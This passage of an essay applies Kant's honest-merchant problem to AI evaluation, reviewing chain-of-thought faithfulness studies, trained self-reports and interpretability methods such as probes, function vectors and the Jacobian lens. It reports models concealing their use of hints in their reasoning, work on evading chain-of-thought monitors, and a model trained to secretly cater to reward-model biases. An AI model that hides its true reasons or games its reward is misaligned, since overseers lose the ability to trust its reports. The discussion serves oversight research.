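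The third experiment is the most informative. Let *x* be a question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and let *x*<sub>h</sub> be the same question with a hint and *c*<sub>h</sub> the reasoning it then writes. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect of the hint that passes through the reasoning is the average of

*p*(*x*, *c*<sub>h</sub>) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The researchers removed the hint from the question but kept the reasoning that the model had written under its influence. This reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even though it never mentioned the hint, so it was not just a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

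This is a good reply to the claim that such reasoning has no effect on what the model does, but it doesn't make the reasoning a good guide to a maxim. A merchant who fears gossip might think up arguments for a fair price and then be persuaded by them. The arguments do affect what he charges, but a customer who hears only the arguments will attribute the wrong maxim to him, because he would have found different ones if he had nothing to fear. His account leaves out the incentive, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

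A stronger defense of stated reasoning concerns tasks that a model can't do without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this case in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Du and colleagues, who are otherwise skeptical, cite them for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that a model's reasoning takes place mainly in its internal states, but makes an exception for tasks that require explicit intermediate steps.

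Most moral test cases require very few steps, such as recognizing that five is more than one or that a tourist won't come back. An evaluator can make the reasoning more informative by making the case harder. She might describe the shop's customers, their contacts and past complaints in so much detail that the model can take the risk of exposure into account only by calculating it in writing. A system that sets prices to protect its reputation can use that calculation, while one that aims only for a fair price needs to work out what the item is worth. If the risk calculation appears, and changing its result changes the price, she has good evidence that the system is protecting its reputation. If the calculation doesn't appear, she has some evidence against this, provided she has checked that the model can't do it without writing it down.

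### Reports of trained preferences

A model's general account of itself is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this by giving models new preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments that differed in five respects, such as size and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character always preferred the option with the higher weighted total. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

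They then used new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each feature. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Versions without the new preferences reached 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people want. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples. The correlations also rose for characters whose preferences the researchers had never trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. Plunkett and colleagues compare these results with a correlation of about 0.80, the highest found for people.

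These results count against the view that a model's account of itself is always invented. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models looked inward, since training on the choices may also have taught them to give matching reports. For an evaluator, the accuracy of the reports matters more than how the models produce them. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, so they can suggest candidate maxims but are not accurate enough to settle on one.

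The method also trains a model on choices without training it on a description of them, whereas developers usually do both. A model trained on a document about how it should behave can repeat the document whether or not its choices follow it. Macbeth's weights appeared in no document, so an accurate report of them had to come from what the model learned from his choices. With an ordinary model, the evaluator has to compare the model's general account with its choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. She can ask the pricing system how much a customer's ability to complain matters, then estimate its actual effect from a few hundred varied sales. Even a perfect match would establish only how much a factor counts, not what end it serves.

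### Self-deception and unfaithful explanation

Kant's agent has a motive for misjudging himself, because he would like to think that he acts from duty. An observer therefore knows to discount his flattering reports. A model's false explanations look similar, but they can arise without the model wishing to think well of itself.

A model's stated reasons can come from the text it learns from. People usually explain a fair price by fairness, so a model trained to predict what people write will tend to give the same explanation. It resembles the shoppers in the stocking experiment, who gave ordinary reasons for choices that may have had another cause. Reward can also shape the reasons a model gives. If human raters prefer answers with respectable reasons, training makes such reasons more frequent whether or not they are true. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training doesn't favor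 accurate reasoning over inaccurate reasoning that reaches the same answer. Consistent with this, Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training with reward led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

The pattern of omissions also differs from what self-flattery would produce, since an agent who wanted to think well of himself would be most reluctant to admit using a stolen answer. In Young's first study, as judged by Claude, the chains of thought acknowledged the stolen answer most often, at 79.4 percent, and the model's own supposed earlier answer least often, at 35.5 percent. Young also cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Perhaps stolen answers and harmful hints are more striking and give the model more to write about.

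Final answers often omit what the chain of thought mentions. In Young's other study, words connected with the stolen answer appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer in 62.7 percent of cases, compared with 38.7 percent for the professor's opinion. This is more like a merchant who keeps accurate private records but gives customers a more respectable account than like one who deceives himself. Young suggests that training, rather than an intention to deceive, produced the gap, but he didn't test this.

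The evaluator therefore has to adapt Kant's rule of suspicion by discounting whichever reasons the training made likely. For most commercial models these will include the flattering ones, so she will often make the same correction as Kant, though on different grounds. A model trained to admit faults might instead make false confessions, and she would then have to discount its self-criticism.

### How much a stated reason counts

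A statement can be weighed as evidence in the same way as a sale, by the ratio of its probabilities under the two maxims. Suppose the pricing system explains a fair price by writing that fairness requires it. If a system acting on honesty would write this 95 percent of the time, and one acting on reputation 90 percent, the statement multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Even 20 such statements would multiply the odds only about threefold if they were independent, and they probably aren't, since one habit of phrasing could produce them all. Suppose instead that the system writes that it charged more because the customer couldn't complain. If a system acting on honesty would write this 1 percent of the time, and one acting on reputation 10 percent, that one statement multiplies the odds of reputation by ten.

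The absence of a mention is also evidence, and an evaluator can measure its strength. If a model acknowledges a certain kind of influence 54 percent of the time, as Young's models did with the professor, it leaves it out the other 46 percent. An evaluator who put the chance of influence at 50 percent and finds no mention of it should lower her estimate to about 32 percent. She shouldn't use the 54 percent for her own system, though, because it comes from exam questions. She can measure her system's rate by adding a line to some sales, for example that a journalist is comparing prices today, and checking how often the reasoning mentions the journalist when the price changes.

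She could adapt the method of Plunkett and colleagues to estimate how often each kind of system would make a given statement. She would train one copy of the model on sales that fit honesty and another on sales that fit reputation, including sales to customers who can't complain. Neither set would include reasons. Then she would ask both copies to explain their prices. If both give the same explanation, it isn't evidence for either maxim over the other. The result is only a guide, because the copies may differ from the original system and each may have learned something other than the maxim she intended.

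A stated reason deserves substantial weight if the model writes it before choosing, and if the choice changes both when the evaluator alters the stated reason and when she changes the factor it names. Most of the evidence then comes from these tests. The stated reason is mainly useful for identifying which factor to change, and that can be very useful because the evaluator might never have thought of it herself.

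An investigator would most like to rely on a system's stated reasons when its behavior fits more than one motive, as with the honest merchant and the merchant who is fond of his customers. If the system writes that it cares about its customers, she can describe some who are rude to it and see whether it changes the price. If she can't devise a case where the two motives would lead to different behavior, the statement is the only evidence she has from the system's outputs, and she can judge it only by how accurate the system's other statements have been.

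## What would count as a maxim inside a network

An evaluator should decide what would count as a maxim before looking for one inside a network, because a large network contains so many numbers that some pattern in them will fit almost any description. Philosophers have proposed criteria for beliefs and intentions in language models. Most of the criteria for a maxim follow from these, although a maxim is neither a belief nor an intention.

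### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Suppose that whenever a child enters the shop, the evaluator finds activity that she associates with the concepts "overcharge" and "child". The network may be representing either "overcharge the child" or "don't overcharge the child". Chalmers (2025) makes this point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* with the concepts "kill" and "humans". He distinguishes concepts from propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. He also distinguishes propositions from the attitudes a system takes toward them. Even if the network represents the proposition "the shop overcharges the child", it may want this, believe that it is happening, or merely suppose it to work out what would follow, as an honest merchant might when wondering what would happen if he cheated the child.

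Attitudes can also be active or dormant. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode its active attitudes and its weights would encode its dormant ones. A maxim is dormant most of the time. A merchant still holds his maxim when the shop is closed. Activations recorded during a single sale could at most show that the maxim was active during that sale.

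Chalmers thinks current methods fall well short of identifying attitudes. To train a probe, researchers need cases with known answers, such as statements they know to be true or false. To train one for goals, they would need to know the network's goals, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes the activations as a short list of active features, doesn't need the answers in advance, but it is better at finding concepts than propositions. Even a feature with a promising label may not be a concept. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but a person can flatter someone without thinking about flattery. Similarly, a feature that is active in every fair sale may not represent fairness as something to aim at.

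As a long-term aim, Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes, ideally with links from each reason to what it supports. For two of Kant's merchants it might look like this:

| Entry | Merchant who cares for his reputation | Honest merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | People go on trusting the shop | The child pays a fair price |
| Judgment | If I overcharge the child, people will hear of it | The lamp is worth 10 coins |
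| Resulting goal | I charge 10 coins | I charge 10 coins |

The honest merchant may also believe that people would hear of it. His log would then contain that judgment too, but without a link to the price. We can use the log to distinguish the two merchants only if it makes sense to say that one of a person's attitudes produced an action while another played no part.

### Propositional modularity

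Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that common sense makes this assumption, which they call propositional modularity. On this view, attitudes are separable states that have content and individually cause other attitudes and behavior. Separability means that a person can gain or lose one attitude while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

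In their example of individual causation, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire could have led her to go. According to common sense, it may be that only her desire to talk to her assistant caused her to go on this occasion, although her desire to send e-mail would have been enough on its own.

A merchant is in the same position if his honesty and his fear of gossip would each have been enough to make him charge a fair price. Changing his circumstances may not reveal which motive moved him. If modularity holds, there is still a fact about which one did, and someone who could see the causes inside him might find it.

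### A network that stores everything together

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network to show how modularity could fail. Network A judges whether statements such as "Dogs have fur" are true. Each statement enters as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The 16 input units feed four hidden units, which feed one output unit. If *x*<sub>i</sub> is the value of input *i*, hidden unit *j* computes

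*h*<sub>j</sub> = σ(*b*<sub>j</sub> + *w*<sub>1j</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>16j</sub>*x*<sub>16</sub>),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*<sub>j</sub>, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for each of ten true statements and below 0.1 for each of six false ones. The network then also accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which had been in its training set.

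Assuming that every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network consists of 68 weights and five constants, and no part of it holds the information that dogs have fur. This is because the code for "Dogs have fleas", 11000011 00111111, has a one everywhere that the code for "Dogs have fur" does, so all 32 input weights that contribute to the answer about fur also contribute to the answer about fleas. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of Network A in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra statement.

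They argue from this as follows:

1. Beliefs, as common sense understands them, are modular.
2. In a network like A, no separate state stores any one proposition, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition helped cause an answer.
3. Therefore nothing in such a network is a belief.
4. If human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defend only the conditional and take no position on how human memory works. They also require that the network be a theory of the mind, not just of the hardware that a more orderly mind runs on. Showing that common sense is wrong about beliefs would not be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, since Ptolemy was wrong about the planets and they exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat, which does not exist because nothing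 in the later theory resembled it.

They add that many differently trained networks could store "Dogs have fur" without sharing any internal feature that could appear in a scientific law. If that holds for larger networks, an evaluator who finds what makes one pricing system honest can't assume that the next version contains anything similar.

### Replies to the argument

Critics reply that a network may store propositions separately in a way that inspecting its weights would not reveal. A computer, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knows the addresses can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out this kind of storage in a network and that it would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that it is likely. Researchers can now look for it by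 altering a state that may store a proposition and checking what else changes.

Other critics identify the belief with the pattern of activation across the hidden units, which is (21, 75, 73, 12) when Network A processes "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last, whereas this pattern exists only while the network is processing the statement. If the critics say instead that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions aren't separable, because the same weights underlie all of them.

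That answer works for Network A, but it is weaker for a language model. Network A judges one statement at a time and never uses one belief to reach another. A language model processes a description of a whole sale, and its activations at each token include thousands of numbers, enough for separate components that represent the child, the lamp and the risk of a complaint. If the evaluator alters the risk component and the price changes but the network's estimate of the lamp's worth does not, then the risk component affected the price independently of that estimate. This can be true even if the weights that computed the risk component have many other uses.

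Some philosophers reject the demand for modularity. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and that attitudes would remain central to explaining people even if brains worked like these networks. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that arguments based on this demand presuppose that common-sense psychology is a theory, which a better theory could replace. An interpretationist may deny this and treat the ascription of beliefs as a way of making sense of conduct. Network A is then no objection to her view, but she may have to give up the idea that there is always a fact about which of her desires Alice acted on. This is a more serious problem for maxims than for beliefs, because Kant's worry about covert self-love is about which motive a person acted on.

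### Criteria for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model because the usual external tests for belief work poorly on LLMs. We can test whether a person thinks P is more likely than Q by letting her choose between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q. But a model can't receive the dollar, and it may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, which internal states can meet to varying degrees.

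| Criterion | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Probes that scored above 80 percent on common facts fell to 40–60 percent once the test included negated sentences |
| Coherence | It treats rephrasings alike and a statement and its negation as opposites | "The cup is to the right of the dog" gets a different reading from "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
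| Uniformity | The same code works in different subject areas | The code works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
| Use | The state guides what the model does | The model's output is the same whatever the state is |

Herrmann and Levinstein stress that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. A state that tracks what most Westerners believe would be accurate on almost any list of settled facts and could also be coherent.

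A maxim isn't true or false, so accuracy applies directly only to the beliefs it relies on. A network can hardly protect the shop's reputation if it usually misjudges who could complain. Uniformity is easier to apply to maxims. If one component produced fair prices for lamps and an unrelated one did so for carpets, the network would have two habits and not yet a single principle.

### Criteria for intentions

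Intentions are closer to maxims because they concern what to do. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five marks of an intention, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman's work. The most basic is a directive function. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge should drop the belief if there is none, but someone who intends to put beer in the fridge should go and get some. Intentions can also be distant, like planning to retire in one's sixties, and abstract, like intending to find a well-paid job without having decided what kind or when.

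Williams's other marks of intention are commitment and a role in planning. A person can have conflicting desires, but an intention settles what she will do, and she doesn't reconsider it without a good reason. It also leads her to form further intentions about the means and to rule out conflicting plans. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls this a "screen of admissibility". The marks depend on one another, since an abstract intention needs planning to fill in the details, and planning requires commitment to something. Williams allows that a state may resemble an intention in some respects and not in others, and he thinks it may be more informative to say which than to give a yes or no.

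An ordinary intention still differs from a maxim in how long it lasts. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) describes a formal account by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque on which an agent keeps a goal until she believes that she has achieved it, that she cannot, or that it no longer matters. The intention to sell this lamp ends with the sale, whereas a maxim of fair pricing must still be there for the next customer. Bratman has a closer counterpart, the "personal policy", which is an intention meant to govern a recurring situation indefinitely. (This is not a policy in the machine-learning sense.)

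### What an internal maxim would need

These criteria suggest three requirements. The table applies them to a network that supposedly charges fair prices to protect the shop's reputation.

| Requirement | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality over circumstances | The same component affects the price for different goods, customers and wordings | Unrelated components set the price in different kinds of sale |
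| A link from act to end | The price follows whatever the network represents as good for the shop's reputation | A risk of complaint leads to the fair price even where that price would harm the reputation |
| Control of the choice | Altering the component alters the price | The network represents the risk but charges the same |

The requirement that a maxim be general comes from the ideas of uniformity, abstraction and Bratman's personal policies. The requirement that it link an act to an end comes from the directive function and planning, and the requirement that it control behavior comes from use and commitment.

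The link is the easiest requirement to overlook. Suppose a network has a component for "this customer could complain", and turning it up produces the fair price. This could be a mere reflex. To check, the evaluator can describe a shop whose customers take a low price as a sign of forgery, so that its reputation depends on charging more than the goods are worth. A network that aims at reputation should raise its price, while one with only the reflex should not. The test applies the principle that a system will do what it believes will bring about what it wants, which Chalmers considers part of what it is to believe and desire.

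The link also has a direction, so winning trust in order to sell more is a different maxim from selling more in order to win trust. A network might respond correctly to both descriptions without representing this difference in structure. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could handle it perfectly by storing the four as a list, with nothing in it that stands for *a*, *b* or *R*. A strict realist will therefore want to know whether the same component represents trust as an end and as a means.

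The evaluator can measure how much control a component has over the network's behavior. Suppose the network charges 10 coins when a customer can complain and 14 when he can't. In a sale where he can't complain, she sets the risk component to the value it has when he can. If the price falls from 14 to 11, the component accounts for 3 of the 4 coins, or 75 percent of the difference, and the rest must have another cause. She can't assume that a component controls behavior just because it has the right content. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models can represent what a user is trying to accomplish without acting on it.

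Even a component that met all three requirements would not settle what the incentive is, and the incentive is the only difference between the honest merchant and the fond one. The criteria for beliefs and intentions don't cover incentives. Work on desire comes closer. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that Cappelen and Dever adopt an account on which one mark of desiring something is a disposition to believe that it is good. An evaluator who counts the incentive as part of the maxim would have to look for something of this kind, such as a state that represents the fair price as good because it is owed to the customer.

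### Whether internal methods can check the requirements

Friedman and Duede doubt that such requirements can be checked by examining a system's internals. Their May 2026 draft describes a common procedure in which researchers find an internal state, list what a belief or an intention typically does, and attribute that attitude if the state fits the list. They object that quite different attitudes may fit the same list, and that researchers can tell them apart only by observing how the system behaves in varied circumstances.

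Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. Bratman defines accepting something as treating it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A merchant may set his prices as if every customer could complain, though he believes most never would. Like belief, acceptance guides choices, has to be fairly coherent and can cover many subjects, so it could meet all of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. Philosophers distinguish the two by varying the evidence and the stakes, since a belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes alone, while what a person accepts may depend on the stakes.

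Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem for commitment. Williams discusses a model that plans to end a rhyming couplet with "hat" while the word "cat" still influences its writing, and he counts this as evidence against commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people often keep a fallback in mind while they carry out a plan, so the model could be committed to "hat" even though "cat" still influences it. One could test for commitment by making "cat" slightly the better choice partway through and seeing whether the model keeps to "hat", as an agent that resists reconsideration would.

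Friedman and Duede are right that activations from a few similar sales can't establish generality. But this is an objection to narrow data more than to internal evidence, because an evaluator can take internal readings in the same varied circumstances in which they would have her observe behavior. To separate belief from acceptance, she can keep the evidence about a customer fixed, raise the cost of a complaint, and check whether the internal estimate of the risk changes along with the price. If only the price changes, the estimate behaves like a belief. Designing data for such a test is, as they say, a research task in itself, but researchers have begun to vary the context in this way. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares the internal traces of the same sub-goal in different programs and programming languages.

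The criteria also already refer to behavior, since nobody can establish use or control without observing what the system does when a state changes. The objection succeeds if "internal methods alone" means reading activations and never looking at outputs, but Herrmann and Levinstein don't propose that. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results and deny only that they provide the largest part of the explanation.

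They would rather study what models do across many conversations, with different instructions and tools, and rely on severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. One of their examples is a set of experiments in which models read or debated about a topic and then changed both their stated opinions and their choices. They point out that one can report this result without saying that the models believe anything. That is enough for someone who only has to decide whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know which of two sufficient motives produced a fair price. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems, and they combine behavioural and representational evidence to study an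 agent that has to reach a goal on a grid.

Friedman and Duede's example from neuroscience is the best case for starting with behavior. Researchers studied how weakly electric fish process signals by applying electrical fields to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realized that prey produce much narrower signals. They then applied signals like these and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. An evaluator who records activations only during ordinary sales could make the same mistake, because a probe trained on them could misidentify a concern with reputation as fairness. She needs recordings from sales in which her candidate maxims predict different prices.

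## What has been found inside trained networks

After recording activations from the right sales, an evaluator can interpret them with four main methods. She can train probes to read a chosen property, use sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, trace how features contribute to an output, or change an internal state and observe the result. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest evidence about causes. The table applies them to a pricing system that may be charging fair prices to protect the shop's reputation.

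| Method | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations carry information about whether this customer could complain | Whether the network uses that information |
| Sparse autoencoder | A feature is active whenever the shop's good name is at stake | Whether the good name is an end, the subject of a belief or just a topic |
| Circuit tracing | In this sale, the good-name feature contributed to the price | Whether the same path sets the price in other sales |
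| Intervention | Changing the good-name feature changes the price | Whether the network aims at a good name or merely reacts to the feature |

### From reading a state to changing it

A probe may detect information that the network never uses. The Othello-GPT probes became stronger evidence that the network uses an internal representation of the board once researchers had also altered that representation and the network's predicted moves changed to match.

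A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector *h* by a sum,

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *b* is a constant, each *d* is the fixed direction of one feature, and nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any given input. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for, often from the inputs on which it is strongest.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes three ways to check what a feature represents, using a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers amplified it, the model named the bridge as the most caloric food at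 McDonald's. Beckmann and Queloz add that sparse autoencoders, which are used to find such features, remain disputed because some of their features fail on new data, match the network's real features poorly or reflect statistical accidents.

The bridge feature passes all three checks but is still far from a maxim. Amplifying it shows its effect at an unnatural strength, which may differ from its effect in an ordinary conversation. The feature also represents a topic, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model does anything for the sake of the bridge.

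Circuit tracing comes closer to showing how an act is linked to its end. For a single input, researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, and draw the result as a graph. In a fair sale, the graph might run from "this customer can complain" to "people will hear of it" to the price. That would be promising, but the graph would cover only one sale. The estimates also treat the network as linear near that input, so researchers still have to alter a feature to confirm that it matters.

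A maxim has to cover many cases, and networks can learn to handle many cases with one procedure. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts to do well on new ones. Its internal complexity often falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced the memorized examples with something simpler. Beckmann and Queloz call the result principled understanding. But a principle in this sense connects facts, as the rule for addition connects sums, and a network could have many such principles without acting for any end. In a pricing system, grokking would at most make it plausible that one mechanism produces all the fair prices.

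### Vectors that carry a task

If a prompt reads "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model can infer from the examples that it should give the opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal state that carries such a task. They began with attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To measure one head's contribution, researchers scramble the examples so that they no longer illustrate anything, insert the head's average output from intact prompts, and compute

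*P*(right answer | scrambled prompt, inserted output) − *P*(right answer | scrambled prompt).

A few attention heads contribute most, and the sum of their average outputs is the function vector. When Todd and colleagues added a function vector to the model's activations on unrelated text, the model performed the task, for example by producing an antonym or a translation. They could also combine some vectors, for example to make the model name the capital of the last country in a list.

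Function vectors clearly meet the requirement of control. But a task such as "given a word, produce its opposite" doesn't specify an end, and neither does the bare rule of charging the list price. Later work casts doubt on the generality of function vectors, which their transfer to unrelated text had suggested.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations between words, such as antonym, cause and plural. They presented each relation in three formats: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used 50 prompts per relation in each format. In four models with 7 to 72 billion weights, a relation's function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts.

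The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, even when the prompts' formats differed. They summed these heads' outputs into "concept vectors". Almost none of these heads were among those that drove the model's answers. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 had at most four in common.

In one test, a prompt gave three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without any added vector, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49 percent to the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows the token whose probability rose most and the increase in percentage points.

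| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French examples | "su", probably the start of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but steadier effects across formats. An evaluator looking for a maxim needs a single component that both generalizes across situations and controls behavior. If pricing systems resemble these models, she could find a state that represents fairness in every kind of sale and a different set of states that determines the price. Neither would be the maxim, because neither would have both properties. Antonyms and plurals are very different from conduct, so these results are a reason to check for both properties in the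 same component, but not a reason to expect failure.

### A plan for one line of verse

A model writing verse can have something like an end, which function vectors lack. In 2025, researchers using circuit tracing found that a model had planned a rhyme word before it wrote the line. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in Anthropic's Claude models. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was already present in the activations at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead.

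The change from "coming" to "morning" is important because it shows that the model chose an earlier word to suit its planned final word, so the planned rhyme guided the steps that led to it. This satisfies the requirement of control and gives some evidence of a link from act to end, which function vectors don't.

The rhyme plan doesn't satisfy the requirement of generality, because it concerned one word in one couplet and had no further use once the line was finished. The merchant's equivalent would be deciding to charge this child 10 coins so that her mother doesn't complain tomorrow. His maxim would be whatever makes him form such plans with every customer. To find the equivalent of a maxim in the model, researchers would have to show that one mechanism leads the model to plan rhymes in many different poems, and that this mechanism serves an end the plans have in common. Finding a thousand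 separate plans would show that the model often plans, but not that a single principle produces the plans.

### States that a model can report and reuse

The method behind the verse experiment is called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. At each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would affect the final layer at that token and all later ones. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

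*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>t</sub>, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

Multiplying an activation by *J* and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranking of words. Because *J* averages over many contexts, a word can rank highly when the model is in a position to output it, even if it isn't about to.

Each word corresponds to a direction in the activations. To swap two words, the researchers measure how much of each direction is present, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. In one test, they prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in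 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The same state can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures occurred when the original word had ranked low before the swap.

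About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers nevertheless compare them to the "global workspace" that some theories of the human mind posit, a limited store that many processes can read. An experiment with 90 prompts supports the comparison. The researchers built a probe for the unstated intermediate and split its direction into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, although that part typically carried only 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variation. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers kept the relevant word directions at their original values. An accurate probe may therefore consist mostly of information that has little effect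 on the answer.

Routine processing doesn't seem to need these states. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in them as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and offered Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right width without any number ranking highly, and changing the numbers didn't move the break. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared and the same change altered its answer.

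This matters for an evaluator because a system may well apply a maxim by routine. A merchant who has charged fair prices for thirty years may still act on the maxim he began with, even though he no longer thinks about it. If a pricing system sets ordinary prices by a similarly fixed routine, the evaluator could search its reportable states, find nothing about honesty or reputation, and wrongly conclude that neither affects the price. She would have a better chance of finding them in difficult sales, which are more likely to require the system to combine several considerations.

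Even a state that appears at the right moment may not control the choice. In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its answer themselves, giving the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the activations, and they interpret this as an unspoken objection. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88 percent of cases.

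### Goals and ethical principles

Three other experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concern states that look more like an end or a principle. One used a model that earlier researchers had trained to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to secretly cater to these biases. "Reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 words when the model started to answer recipe requests, questions about itself and even "What is 17 times 23?", but they never did in a comparison model.

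This state is present in such different conversations that it has the generality the planned rhyme lacked, and its content could be an end. But the researchers only read the state and didn't change it, so they have no evidence that it controls the model's answers. Its content is also ambiguous, because the model had learned that the scoring systems were biased, and "reward" and "bias" may express that belief rather than an aim to please those systems.

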